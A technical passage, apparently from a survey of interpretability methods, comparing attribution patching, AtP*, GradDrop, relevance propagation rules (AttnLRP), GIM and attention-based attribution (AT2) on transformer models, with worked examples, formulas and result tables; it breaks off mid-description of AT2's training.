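Kramár and colleagues correct the problem by computing the softmax exactly and using the gradient only for what follows it. For a query at position $i$, the procedure is:

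1. Run the model on both prompts and record the queries, keys and attention weights.
2. Combine the query from the other prompt with the original keys, and apply the softmax to get the patched weights $A'_{ij}$.
3. Multiply the change in each weight by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight, and add up the results.

$$\hat I_{\text{query}} = \sum_j (A'_{ij} - A_{ij})\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial A_{ij}}$$

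In the two-token example, the weights change by −0.88 and +0.88 and the gradients are 1 and 0, so the estimate of −0.88 is exact.

The corrected estimate is a weight-times-gradient score whose baseline is the patched weights instead of zero. If $A'_{ij}$ is zero and the other weights are unchanged, the estimate is $-A_{ij}\,\partial f/\partial A_{ij}$, which is the ordinary score with its sign reversed because it measures the change in $f$ rather than the decrease. Both sets of weights sum to 1, so the corrected estimate also includes the effect of changes in attention to the other tokens, which the ordinary score leaves out.

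A key takes more work, because many positions may read from it. Recomputing the softmax for each key in turn would take a number of operations proportional to the cube of the prompt's length. But when only one logit in a row changes, the other weights keep their proportions to each other. With $g_{ij}$ for the gradient at weight $A_{ij}$, the estimate for the key at position $j$ is therefore

$$\hat I_{\text{key}} = \sum_i \frac{A'_{ij} - A_{ij}}{1 - A_{ij}}\Big(g_{ij} - \sum_m A_{im}\,g_{im}\Big)$$

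which takes a number of operations proportional only to the square of the length. For all the queries and keys together, the correction costs less than two forward passes.

The formula for patching a key has two results from the three-token example as limiting cases. When the patched key sends the token's weight to zero, the formula gives the effect of removing the token and renormalising the other weights. When the key barely changes, the formula gives the gradient at the attention logit times the change in the logit. In an intermediate case, where a new key lowers token 2's weight from 0.3 to 0.1, the output changes by $(-0.2/0.7)\times(3 - 1.3) = -0.49$, compared with −0.73 when the weight falls to zero.

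Value vectors need no such correction, because a head's output is linear in them when the attention weights are fixed. The method still approximates everything after the head linearly, including the softmaxes of later heads. The estimate can therefore be wrong if a later head is saturated, or if attention self-repair shifts a later head's attention to similar content elsewhere.

### Effects that cancel

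A component can affect the output directly, through the residual stream, and indirectly, through later layers that take its output as input. Later layers sometimes compensate for a change, so the two effects can have opposite signs. Suppose the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, for a total of 0.10. If nonlinearities make the gradient overestimate the size of the indirect effect by only 10%, the estimated total is $1.00 - 0.99 = 0.01$, a tenth of the true value.

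The remedy of Kramár and colleagues is called GradDrop. It repeats the backward pass once for each of the model's $L$ layers, each time blocking the gradient through one layer, and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates:

$$\hat c = \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\big|\hat I_{\ell}\big|$$

Here $\hat I_\ell$ is the estimate with layer $\ell$ blocked. The divisor is $L-1$ because blocking the component's own layer always gives zero.

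If the model in the example has 36 layers and one later layer causes the whole indirect effect, blocking that layer gives an estimate of 1.00, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and the other 34 estimates stay at 0.01. The average is 0.038, nearly four times the original estimate. The component moves up the ranking, but the number is still far from 0.10 and no longer shows the effect's sign. A component whose effects cancel exactly would also get a positive score. GradDrop therefore helps avoid missing candidates but doesn't estimate their effects more accurately.

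There is little direct evidence for cancellation. GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of three neurons in Pythia-12B that attribution patching had badly underestimated. For two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, compared with a median of 0.77 among neurons that have a direct effect. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have occurred between indirect paths. Cancellation also tends to depend on the pair of prompts, and GradDrop helped less when Kramár and colleagues averaged over many pairs.

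### Finding the largest effects

AtP\* combines the two corrections. Kramár and colleagues tested it on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. The prompts included a pair about cities and countries (Barcelona and Spain, Beijing and China), a pair like Nanda's about who gave whom a drink, and a pair of unrelated passages. They also used 120 pairs with different names and 100 pairs in which the next word should be "a" or "an". They altered the clean run and measured the change in the log-probability of the correct next token.

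They compared AtP\* and plain attribution patching with four methods that use real patches throughout:

- Patching components one at a time in random order.
- Patching random subsets, and comparing the average effect of subsets that include a component with that of subsets that don't.
- Patching fixed blocks of components and then searching the blocks with the largest effects.
- Searching in the same way through blocks nested inside larger blocks.

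All but the first assume that the effect of patching a group is roughly the sum of its members' effects.

In the test, each method ranks the components, and the researcher then verifies their effects by actually patching them in that order. The test measures how many forward passes each method needs to find and confirm the components with the largest effects. Underestimating a component's effect is worse than overestimating it, because the researcher may never patch a component far down the list. An overestimate wastes only one pass, since the actual patch reveals the error.

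Attribution patching clearly beat all four alternatives, and AtP\* usually improved on it. For queries and keys, most of the improvement came from recomputing the softmax. Few misses remained. Finding 90% of the most important components took much less work than finding all of them. Performance dropped only somewhat on the pair of unrelated passages, so the method doesn't seem to need carefully matched prompts.

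When Kramár and colleagues patched clean values into the corrupted run, as Nanda does, the corrected method did noticeably worse on the name prompts. They have no satisfactory explanation. Saturation may be part of it, because reversing the direction changes where the gradient is taken, but the correction should already handle saturation in the softmax next to the patched query or key.

The AtP\* paper recommends the full method for a single pair of prompts. Over many pairs, it suggests attribution patching with only the softmax correction for attention components, and plain attribution patching for neurons. Ordinary patching may be better for whole layers, because there are few of them and their effects are less linear. To check for missed components, a researcher can set aside those ranked highest and patch random subsets of the rest. A statistical test on the results then gives an upper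 bound, at a chosen confidence level, on the largest effect among the remaining components.

Kramár and colleagues tested only rankings, so their results don't show whether the estimates match the measured effects in size. This matters less when the top-ranked components are verified, because their measured effects then replace the estimates.

### The size of the errors

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compares the sizes of estimated and measured effects. For the five components with the largest measured effects, it reports the average error of the estimates as a percentage of the range of measured effects. The models are small by current standards, and the components are mostly attention head outputs and neurons.

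Their correction adds the next term of the Taylor expansion:

$$f(n') - f(n) \;\approx\; \delta\cdot\frac{\partial f}{\partial n} + \tfrac12\,\delta^{\top} H\,\delta, \qquad \delta = n' - n$$

The matrix $H$ holds the second derivatives of the output with respect to $n$. Computing the term takes one extra backward pass for each component and doesn't require the full matrix. A multi-step version divides the patch into equal parts and applies the formula to each. The table compares these with integrated gradients, computed separately for each component along the path from $n$ to $n'$ in 10 steps. Dashes mark combinations that Zhang and Wang did not run.

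| Model and task | Attribution patching | Second-order | Second-order, 5 steps | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 | 3.30 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 | 17.26 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 | – |
| Gemma-2-2B, comparing numbers | 7.41 | 0.62 | – | – |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.71 | 43.16 | 40.66 | 40.57 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.19 | 50.50 | 48.69 | – |

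The error of attribution patching ranged from 7% to 69% across all 14 combinations of model and task. Whether the method satisfies agreement, as Madsen and colleagues define it, therefore depends heavily on the task.

The results for facts are puzzling because integrated gradients for a single component must converge to the measured effect as the number of steps grows, yet the error is still about 40% after 10 steps. Either the output changes very abruptly somewhere along the path, or something other than curvature contributes to the error.

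Underestimating a head's effect can distort an account of how a model works. In GPT-2, for example, head 11 of layer 4 has the seventh-largest measured effect on the name task, but attribution patching underestimated this effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked the head 27th. The second-order correction moved it up to 12th.

Zhang and Wang argue that most of the error comes from the network after the patched component, so corrections like AtP\*'s, which handle only the nearest nonlinearity, are incomplete. They found that the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times the local curvature and almost uncorrelated with it. But they measured this for neurons and left AtP\* out of their results because it works on different components, so their finding doesn't show that recomputing the softmax fails for queries and keys.

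The two-token example is a case where the softmax correction does better. These are the estimates when the first logit falls by 10:

| Method | Change in output |
|---|---|
| Gradient at the original logit | −0.003 |
| With the second-order term | −0.020 |
| Gradient at the midpoint, a logit of 3 | −0.452 |
| Second-order, 5 steps | −0.950 |
| Recomputed weights times gradient | −0.880 |
| Measured | −0.880 |

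A second-order correction hardly helps, because the curve's slope and curvature are both tiny at the start. Taking the gradient halfway between the two runs recovers about half of the change. *Whose Effect Is It?* found midpoint gradients much more accurate than this when patching a model's whole internal state at the position that produces the answer. In those experiments, freezing the attention weights preserved 90% of the patch's effect, so most of the effect did not pass through a softmax.

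Zhang and Wang also propose dividing the size of the second-order term by the size of the first-order estimate, and treating a high ratio as a warning that the estimate may be wrong. In Pythia-410M, 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half had a ratio above 0.3, but only 36% of the estimates with a ratio above 0.3 were wrong by that much. In the two-token example the ratio is 5, so this method would flag the estimate, even though the correction can't fix it.

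*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compares estimated with measured effects in two models that turn images and instructions into robot movements. The correlation was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 but only 0.089 in π0.5, indistinguishable from zero. Good results on one model therefore don't guarantee good results on another of the same kind.

### Spending a limited number of real patches

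If real patches are needed anyway, they can also show how the remaining estimates are wrong. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) reports that within a single prompt, the errors for many components have the same sign. The method patches a small sample of components, spread evenly from the lowest estimates to the highest. It then adds the sample's median error to every unchecked estimate and uses its remaining patches on the components with the largest estimates.

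With 256 real patches per layer, this lowered the average error for neurons by 17 to 26% in Gemma-2-9B, 11 to 24% in Qwen3-14B and 14 to 18% in Qwen3-32B, compared with using the same computing time entirely on the largest estimates. The sample has to be representative. When Zhang and colleagues took the median error from the components with the largest estimates instead, the error went up in eight of nine settings.

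The extra step made almost no difference to finding the most important components, because both approaches already found nearly all of the ten largest effects. This supports the advice of Nanda and of Kramár and colleagues to verify from the top of the list. The correction is worthwhile when someone needs accurate effect sizes for thousands of components, because verification alone can be slow. In Gemma-2-9B, verification alone took 32 patches per layer to reduce the total error to 1% of the total effect for subject–verb agreement, 2,416 for names and 5,664 for facts.

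Errors can also recur across prompts. Zhang and colleagues measured the errors in the estimated effects of attention heads on some prompts, then used them to correct the heads' average estimated effects on others. This reduced the error of the averages by 75 to 79% in two Qwen models on prompts about facts. But on prompts about names, it raised the error by 52% in one of the models, probably because the researchers had measured each head only on prompts where its estimated effect was large.

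### Learning a ranking instead of estimating it

Accurate effects for single components may still give a poor ranking when the aim is to find a group that works together. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, train the scores directly for that aim. Every component starts with a score of zero. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Choose a random number $k$ of components to keep.
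2. Turn the scores into a soft mask whose entries lie between 0 and 1 and sum to $k$, with higher scores closer to 1.
3. Run the model with each component mixed from its normal value and its value on the other prompt, in the proportion given by the mask.
4. Adjust the scores so that the model better preserves its original answer.

Because $k$ varies during training, one list of scores serves for groups of every size.

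Arora and colleagues tested the method on the 2025 Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. The benchmark keeps the highest-ranked components, patches all the others and measures how much of the original difference between the two answers remains. It averages this over groups of different sizes. On the public leaderboard, the learned scores reached 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the next entry.

A score of 1 would mean that the groups preserve the model's original preference on average, so 5.6 means they favour the right answer far more strongly than the whole model does. A ranking can produce such a high score by leaving out components that reduce the preference for that answer. The score is therefore weak evidence that a group reproduces the model's normal behaviour. Arora and colleagues recognise this problem and add a second measure, which counts only whether the right answer still wins and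 gives more weight to small groups. On that measure, integrated gradients came close to the learned scores and did better for some types of component.

The learned scores also beat a ranking by the measured effect of patching each component alone. Those measured effects are accurate for patching one component while all the others stay normal, but the benchmark patches most of the model at once. Michel and colleagues' gate scores likewise guide pruning better than measured single-head effects do.

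Where gradient-based rankings did poorly, they differed from the learned ranking mainly on MLP blocks and much less on attention heads. This is encouraging for attribution patching of whole heads, but the benchmark doesn't separate queries and keys, where the saturated softmax causes errors.

The learned scores are also mathematically related to attribution patching. Arora and colleagues prove that the first update to a component's score depends on the component's difference between the two prompts times its gradient, minus an average over all components. The gradient comes from a run in which the other components are already partly patched. Later steps repeat the calculation as the mask changes, so the scores come to reflect what a component does when others are missing. This effect can't be measured from a single pair of unpatched runs.

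## Changing how gradients pass through attention

Kramár and colleagues correct for a misleading gradient by recomputing the softmax with the patched query or key. Other researchers keep the single backward pass but change its rules for attention, normalisation and multiplication. Their scores are still products of activations and a gradient-like quantity, but this quantity is no longer the derivative of the model's output, so it is less clear which intervention the scores estimate.

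### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Chefer and colleagues used in the first of their two methods, divides the output score among the inputs one layer at a time. For a linear layer with outputs $z_j = \sum_i w_{ji} x_i$, the rule is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{w_{ji}\,x_i}{z_j}\,R_j$$

The total stays the same from layer to layer, which is called conservation. It is completeness applied to every layer separately.

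*XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) shows that multiplying each input by its gradient is also a form of LRP. If the relevance of any quantity is its value times its gradient, the chain rule passes relevance back from an output $y_j$ to an input $x_i$ in the proportion $(x_i/y_j)\cdot \partial y_j/\partial x_i$. For a linear layer, this is the rule above.

In a transformer, this version breaks conservation in two places. One is layer normalisation, which divides a vector by its spread. Doubling the vector leaves the result unchanged, so the products of inputs and gradients sum to almost zero, and nearly all the relevance disappears. The other is the attention head, where a token affects the output through the attention weights as well as the values. In the three-token example, suppose the logits are 1.79, 1.10 and 0, which give the weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The values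 account for the whole output of 1.3, but the keys and the query each add 0.24 through the logits, so the total is 1.78.

### Two rules for the attention weights

Ali and colleagues restore conservation by treating both the attention weights and the normalisation factor as constants during the backward pass. A head is then a linear layer whose coefficients are its attention weights, and the ordinary LRP rule applies:

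$$R(v_j) = \sum_i \frac{A_{ij}\,v_j}{\sum_m A_{im}\,v_m}\,R(r_i)$$

The formula applies to each component of the vectors separately and assigns no attribution to queries and keys. To implement it, a programmer marks the two quantities as constants and multiplies inputs by gradients as usual. For a single head, the rule gives each token $A_{ij}\,u_i \cdot v_j$, which equals the weight-times-gradient score.

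Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, also send relevance through the attention weights. Their method needs two more rules. When a weight multiplies a value, each receives half the relevance of the product. This is the Shapley value of each factor if the baseline is zero. The relevance of the weights then passes through a first-order approximation of the softmax to the attention logits:

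$$R(s_{ij}) = s_{ij}\Big(R(A_{ij}) - A_{ij}\sum_m R(A_{im})\Big)$$

From there, half goes to the query and half to the keys. The table applies both rules to the three-token example.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention fixed, relevance of the values | 0.60 | 0.90 | −0.20 | 1.30 |
| AttnLRP, relevance of the values | 0.30 | 0.45 | −0.10 | 0.65 |
| AttnLRP, relevance of the logits | −0.16 | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.12 |

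The weights receive a relevance of 0.65, but only 0.12 of this reaches the logits. Achtibat and colleagues assign the rest to a hidden bias in the softmax, which returns equal weights even when every logit is zero. They count this share as preserved, although no token receives it.

The relevance of a logit is half the product of the logit and its gradient, so adding the same constant to every logit also changes their relevance scores. If the shift comes from a constant added to every key, its effect cancels before the relevance reaches the tokens, so the logits' scores change but the tokens' scores don't.

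### Testing the two rules

Ali and colleagues replaced every word of a text with an unknown-word token, restored the words in order of relevance, and measured the area under the curve of the correct class's probability. A larger area is better. Chefer and colleagues' generic method multiplies weight-times-gradient scores across layers.

| Score | IMDB | SST-2 | Hate speech in tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
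| Generic method | 0.872 | 0.821 | 0.762 |
| Input × gradient | 0.920 | 0.847 | 0.772 |
| Attention weights fixed | 0.911 | 0.855 | 0.797 |
| Normalisation fixed | 0.935 | 0.907 | 0.829 |
| Both fixed | 0.939 | 0.908 | 0.838 |

Most of the improvement comes from holding the normalisation factor constant. Holding only the attention weights constant helps a little on two of these datasets and makes the result slightly worse on IMDB.

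Achtibat and colleagues removed tokens in order of relevance, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least, and measured the area between the two resulting curves. The table compares their method with others on an image classifier and on LLaMA 2 7B, a language model from 2023.

| Score | ViT-B-16, ImageNet | LLaMA 2, IMDB | LLaMA 2, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input × gradient | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
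| Integrated gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| Attention rollout | 1.31 | −0.64 | −3.49 |
| Generic method | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 |
| Attention fixed | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| Attention fixed, γ rule | 6.06 | – | – |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 |

On the image classifier, nearly all of AttnLRP's advantage comes from the γ rule, a less noisy version of the rule for linear layers. When both methods use that rule, sending relevance through the attention weights adds only 0.13. The gain on the language model is larger, but the change to attention may not account for all of it, because the methods also differ in the MLP layers. AttnLRP passes relevance unchanged through the activation functions there, while Ali and colleagues use the ordinary gradient. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) likewise notes that early versions of LRP for transformers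 applied its rules only inside the attention blocks.

Achtibat and colleagues checked how often the token rated most relevant was part of the answer in a question-answering task. In Mixtral 8x7b, it was for 96% of questions with AttnLRP, compared with 50% when attention was fixed. In Flan-T5-XL, the figures were 94% and 91%. Mixtral's larger gap is probably due to its additional softmax and multiplication steps outside the attention heads. This test also measures plausibility, since a model may rely on words outside the answer.

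*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing a causal estimate. The researchers masked each token in turn so that no position in BERT could attend to it, with the remaining attention weights renormalised in every layer, and recorded the change in the predicted class's score. They correlated these changes with the relevance scores and measured the area between the two removal curves.

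| Score | SST, correlation | SST, area | IMDB, correlation | IMDB, area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured effect of each token | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Attention fixed | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

On SST, the fixed-attention rule, which ignores changes in the attention weights, predicts the effect of masking a token much better than the rule that includes those changes, even though masking does change the weights. You et al. attribute the second rule's worse predictions to the linear approximation of the softmax. When the fixed-attention rule was applied to only some layers, it helped most in the middle and later ones. On IMDB, both rules predict the effect of masking about equally poorly.

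But AttnLRP's area is slightly larger than that of the measured effects on SST, and twice as large on IMDB. A method can therefore score best on a test that removes many tokens and still predict the effects of single removals badly. You et al. also rescaled the scores for each text to sum to 1, so their correlations don't test whether the predicted effects are the right size.

### Identical functions, different explanations

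You et al. object that the half-and-half rule's result depends on how the computation is written. Take $y = x_1 x_2 x_3$. If a program computes this as $(x_1 x_2)x_3$, the rule gives $x_3$ half the relevance and $x_1$ and $x_2$ a quarter each. If the program computes $x_1(x_2 x_3)$, $x_1$ gets half instead.

| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance, $(x_1 x_2)x_3$ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Relevance, $x_1(x_2 x_3)$ | 12 | 6 | 6 |
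| Integrated gradients from zero | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Input × gradient | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| True drop, input set to zero | 24 | 24 | 24 |

Plain input times gradient violates conservation because its scores sum to 72, but it is the only method here that predicts the effect of removing each input. In this case, no scores can both satisfy conservation and accurately predict single removals, just as no scores could both satisfy completeness and match the true drops in the sigmoid example.

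To test a real network, You and colleagues trained an image classifier with attention but no softmax. Without the softmax, $(QK^{\top})V$ and $Q(K^{\top}V)$ are the same function. AttnLRP's scores for the two versions correlated at 0.79 instead of 1, and their correlations with the measured effects were 0.07 and −0.07. Integrated gradients gave identical scores for both versions, but these correlated with the measured effects at −0.37, so a method can explain the same function consistently and still be inaccurate.

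In an ordinary transformer, the softmax prevents this regrouping, so the objection matters less in practice when AttnLRP is applied to language models. But it does show that the equal split is a convention, so it can't be used to determine how much of an output a particular attention weight caused.

### Why a head attends where it does

Fixing the attention weights avoids these problems but leaves the weights unexplained. Anthropic accepted this limitation in its 2025 attribution graphs, introduced in *Circuit Tracing*. An attribution graph is a diagram of how a model arrives at one output. Its nodes are mostly features, learned internal variables that often correspond to a recognisable concept. To obtain them, Anthropic trained a cross-layer transcoder, a network that imitates the model's MLP layers, and substituted it for those layers in a "replacement model".

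The graph holds the attention weights and normalisation factors fixed at their values from the original run. The input to each feature is then a sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error terms, so the gradient gives the exact direct effect of one feature on another. These effects are exact only within the replacement model with its attention frozen. Changing a feature in the original model may also change later attention weights, and the graph has no edge for that effect.

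Kamath and colleagues add the missing part by explaining attention in terms of pairs of features. This works because an attention logit is the product of a query and a key. If the vector at the reading position is a sum of features $x_i^{(a)}$ and the vector at the source is a sum of features $x_j^{(b)}$, then, leaving out biases and position information,

$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}}\sum_{a,b} \big(W_q\,x_i^{(a)}\big)\cdot\big(W_k\,x_j^{(b)}\big)$$

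Each term measures how much a feature at the reading position and a feature at the source position together raise the logit. In a text about Aunt Sally, a list of these terms could show which features at "Aunt" and "Sally" make the head connect the two words.

The sum is exact for the logit but not for the attention weight, which also depends on the competing logits. To account for this, Franco and colleagues split each earlier component's output along the directions that the head's queries and keys respond to, and call each piece a signal. They rank the signals by estimated effect on the attention weight, remove the top one, recompute the whole softmax row, and repeat until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed signals were therefore jointly necessary for the head to attend as it did, although a greedy search may not find the smallest such set.

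They also removed some of these signals while the model did a task that required completing a sentence with the right name. This often changed performance, even though the altered vectors kept nearly the same length and had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 with the originals. Gross disruption is therefore unlikely to explain the effects.

Knowing which signals cause an attention weight doesn't always make them understandable. Franco and colleagues had a language model describe each signal, then checked whether the description fitted texts where the signal was strong better than it fitted random texts. It did for 63% of signals in GPT-2 Small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* takes a related approach, looking for small groups of directions in which queries and keys match. Its abstract still describes the field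 as lacking tools to understand why a model attends to a particular token.

### Attention self-repair

In *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025), Edin, Christensen and colleagues keep the attention weights in the backward pass but change the softmax gradient. The change is meant to correct for attention self-repair, in which the softmax moves weight from a removed position to others with similar content.

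Suppose a head reads from three tokens with logits 5, 5 and 0 and values 1, 1 and 0. The first two tokens each get an attention weight of 0.498, and the third gets 0.003. The output is 0.997.

| Drop in output | One twin | Both twins |
|---|---|---|
| Removal with renormalising | 0.003 | 0.997 |
| Removal without renormalising | 0.498 | 0.997 |
| Weight times gradient | 0.498 | 0.997 |

Removing one twin and renormalising the attention weights gives nearly all of its weight to the other, so the output barely changes. Edin and colleagues compare this to Judea Pearl's firing squad example, in which stopping one of two soldiers doesn't save the prisoner because the other still shoots.

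Weight times gradient is unaffected, because it describes removing a position without renormalising the other weights. The problem arises at the attention logits, before the softmax. The gradient at each twin's logit is $a_j(g_j - y) = 0.498 \times (1 - 0.997) \approx 0.0017$, so anything that acts through the queries or keys appears unimportant. This is softmax saturation spread over two positions, since the twins together behave like a single token with a weight of 0.997, although neither has a weight close to 1. Edin and colleagues prove more generally that if all the positions with appreciable weight have the same gradient at their weights, the gradients at their logits are close to zero.

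To measure how common self-repair is, Edin and colleagues took the 1% of attention weights with the largest weight-times-gradient scores. They counted a case when at least two positions in a weight's row had weights above 0.01 and the gradients at those weights were nearly equal. Every input had such cases, and the average per input ranged from 65 to 1,200, depending on the model and dataset. The counts depend on these thresholds, which they chose only to get a countable set.

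In the cases they found, removing the two largest logits together had a bigger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each alone. This follows algebraically from renormalising when the positions have equal gradients, so the experiment is more useful as evidence that self-repair is common than as an independent test of the mechanism.

### Three changes to the backward pass

Their method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), leaves the forward pass alone and makes three changes to the backward pass.

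The change aimed at self-repair divides the logits by a temperature of 2 before computing the gradient of the softmax. This evens out the attention weights and gives the third token more influence on the gradient. In the twin example, the weights used for the gradient become 0.480, 0.480 and 0.039, and the gradient at each twin's logit rises from 0.0017 to 0.0189. (The new gradient omits the chain rule's factor of 1/2, which would halve it.) The table shows what each gradient predicts if a patch lowers a twin's logit from 5 to 0.

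| Drop in output | One twin patched | Both twins patched |
|---|---|---|
| Measured | 0.003 | 0.330 |
| Ordinary gradient | 0.008 | 0.017 |
| GIM's softmax gradient | 0.095 | 0.189 |

GIM's gradient is much closer to the effect of patching both twins, although it is still too small. It overestimates the effect of patching only one twin by a factor of nearly 30.

GIM also holds the normalisation factor constant, as Ali and colleagues do. GIM does this because of another form of self-repair. Removing a component usually shortens the vector, so layer normalisation enlarges what remains and partly offsets the loss.

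The last change halves the gradient wherever two quantities that depend on the same input are multiplied. Edin and colleagues give an example with $X = 3$, a query of $4X = 12$ and a key of $5X = 15$, whose product is 180. Setting $X$ to zero lowers the product by 180, but the gradient times $X$ is 360, because it counts the change in the query and the change in the key separately. Halving it gives the correct 180. GIM applies this to the products of queries and keys, the products of attention weights and values, and the gates of MLP layers, following Achtibat and colleagues' half-and-half rule.

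The correction is right for complete removal but wrong for small changes. If $X$ falls from 3 to 2.7, the product falls by 34.2, whereas the ordinary gradient predicts a fall of 36 and the halved gradient predicts 18. The correction is also wrong if the removed component affects only one factor. Removing something that supplies the whole query and none of the key lowers the product by 180, but the halved gradient predicts 90. Edin and colleagues acknowledge this second problem and call the correction an oversimplification.

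### GIM on Gemma, Llama and Qwen

Edin and colleagues first tested GIM on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Arora and colleagues also used. They scored the connections between components with attribution patching, but replaced the ordinary backward pass with GIM's. The benchmark keeps the highest-scoring connections and patches the rest. GIM averaged 2.13 over 11 combinations of model and task, compared with 1.56 for the best version of integrated gradients, 0.93 for ordinary attribution patching and 0.27 for random scores. On the name task, GIM scored 3.54 in Gemma-2 2B, 2.54 in Llama-3.1 8B and 2.02 in Qwen-2.5 0.5B.

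As with Arora and colleagues' scores, a value above 1 doesn't mean that the selected connections reproduce the model's normal behaviour. On the benchmark's other measure, how closely the selected connections match the whole model, GIM was only about as good as integrated gradients. Because this measure ignores the sign of the scores, Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM is better at telling helpful connections from harmful ones.

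Like Arora and colleagues' learned scores, GIM beat a ranking made by actually patching one connection at a time in Qwen. It scored 2.02 against 1.21 on names and 2.47 against 0.85 on multiple-choice questions. In GPT-2, patching scored slightly higher than GIM (2.30 against 2.24).

They then scored input tokens in seven instruction-tuned models on six classification and question-answering datasets. Comprehensiveness is how far the model's confidence falls when the top-scoring tokens are removed, and higher is better. Sufficiency is how far confidence falls when only those tokens are kept, and lower is better. The table below averages the reported results over datasets and models, with comprehensiveness first in each cell.

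| Score | Gemma-2 (2B, 9B) | Llama-3 (1B, 3B, 8B) | Qwen-2.5 (1.5B, 3B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input × gradient | 0.11, 0.49 | 0.41, 0.64 | 0.49, 0.63 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.44, 0.21 | 0.46, 0.54 | 0.32, 0.64 |
| AttnLRP | – | 0.68, 0.40 | 0.70, 0.39 |
| GIM | 0.49, 0.12 | 0.69, 0.37 | 0.70, 0.35 |

Both methods with modified gradients do far better than input times gradient. GIM does slightly better than the other, mostly in sufficiency.

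Edin and colleagues also removed each of GIM's changes in turn, on five of the models. These are averages over the 30 combinations of model and dataset:

| Version | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Full GIM | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Ordinary softmax gradient | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Normalisation not fixed | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Products not halved | 0.36 | 0.60 |

The softmax correction for self-repair contributes the least of GIM's changes. Without it, GIM is close to AttnLRP, which also holds the normalisation factor constant and halves gradients through products, so their similar results make sense. Edin and colleagues chose the correction's temperature using Gemma-2 2B on two of the test datasets, which may slightly favour the full version. The experiments give good reason to change how gradients pass through normalisation and multiplication, but much less reason to think that self-repair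 made the ordinary scores poor. However, the comparison covered only input tokens, and the softmax correction may matter more for connections into queries and keys.

### What a modified gradient estimates

The modified gradient treats attention weights and normalisation factors as constants, so it gives a first-order estimate of the effect of changing a token's vector while holding both at their values from the original run. A second forward pass with those values fixed can check the estimate. The result may differ greatly from the effect of deleting the word in an ordinary run, where the attention weights in later layers can change in response.

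For a single multiplication, the half-and-half rule gives each factor the average effect of removing it before and after the other. Once many layers have repeated this split, no single experiment would produce the final score. AttnLRP's relevance score for a word can't be judged right or wrong as a predicted effect until someone adds a claim about what happens when the word changes.

GIM's softmax gradient is meant to estimate the effect of changing several attention logits together, and Edin and colleagues report that it does this better than the ordinary gradient in the cases they identified as self-repair. But a temperature of 2 doesn't specify which logits change or by how much. In the twin example, the right estimate depends on where the change begins. If an earlier component contributes to both twins' keys, removing it lowers both logits, and the ordinary gradient badly underestimates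 the effect. Patching only one twin's key does have a small effect, which recomputing the softmax as in AtP\* gives exactly.

Edin and colleagues accept that the choice between individual and joint effects depends on the causal question. GIM treats every change as affecting all the interacting logits, because working out which ones it affects is impractical in deep models, where the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers.

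## Learning to predict the effect of removing text from attention weights

Most of the scores so far start from a formula, and researchers test them afterwards by removing something. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) instead start by removing random parts of the text that a language model reads. They measure how the probability of the model's response changes and learn to predict those changes from the attention weights. Their method, Attribution with Attention (AT2), can then score a new text without removing anything from it.

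The aim is to find which parts of a document, or of the reasoning a model writes before it answers, influenced a given sentence of its response. A part has influence if removing it makes the sentence less probable. Influence is therefore defined by changes to the text, and the attention weights only provide information about it that takes little compute to obtain.

### One coefficient per head

In one example, Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, reads a report of an American football game and writes that a kicker made field goals of 27, 21 and 25 yards. One attention head puts large weights on exactly these numbers in the report, while two others attend to words that seem unrelated. Averaging the weights over all heads mixes the useful ones with the rest, so AT2 gives each head its own coefficient.

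Let $\bar A_h(s)$ be head $h$'s total attention weight on the tokens of source $s$, averaged over the tokens of the generated sentence. A source can be a token, a sentence or a passage. Its score is

$$w_s = \sum_h \theta_h\, \bar A_h(s)$$

where the sum covers every head in every layer and $\theta_h$ is the head's coefficient. To predict the result of removing several sources, AT2 adds up the scores of those that remain:

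$$\hat f(z) = \sum_s z_s\, w_s$$

Here $z_s$ is 1 if source $s$ remains and 0 if it is gone. The training goes as follows:

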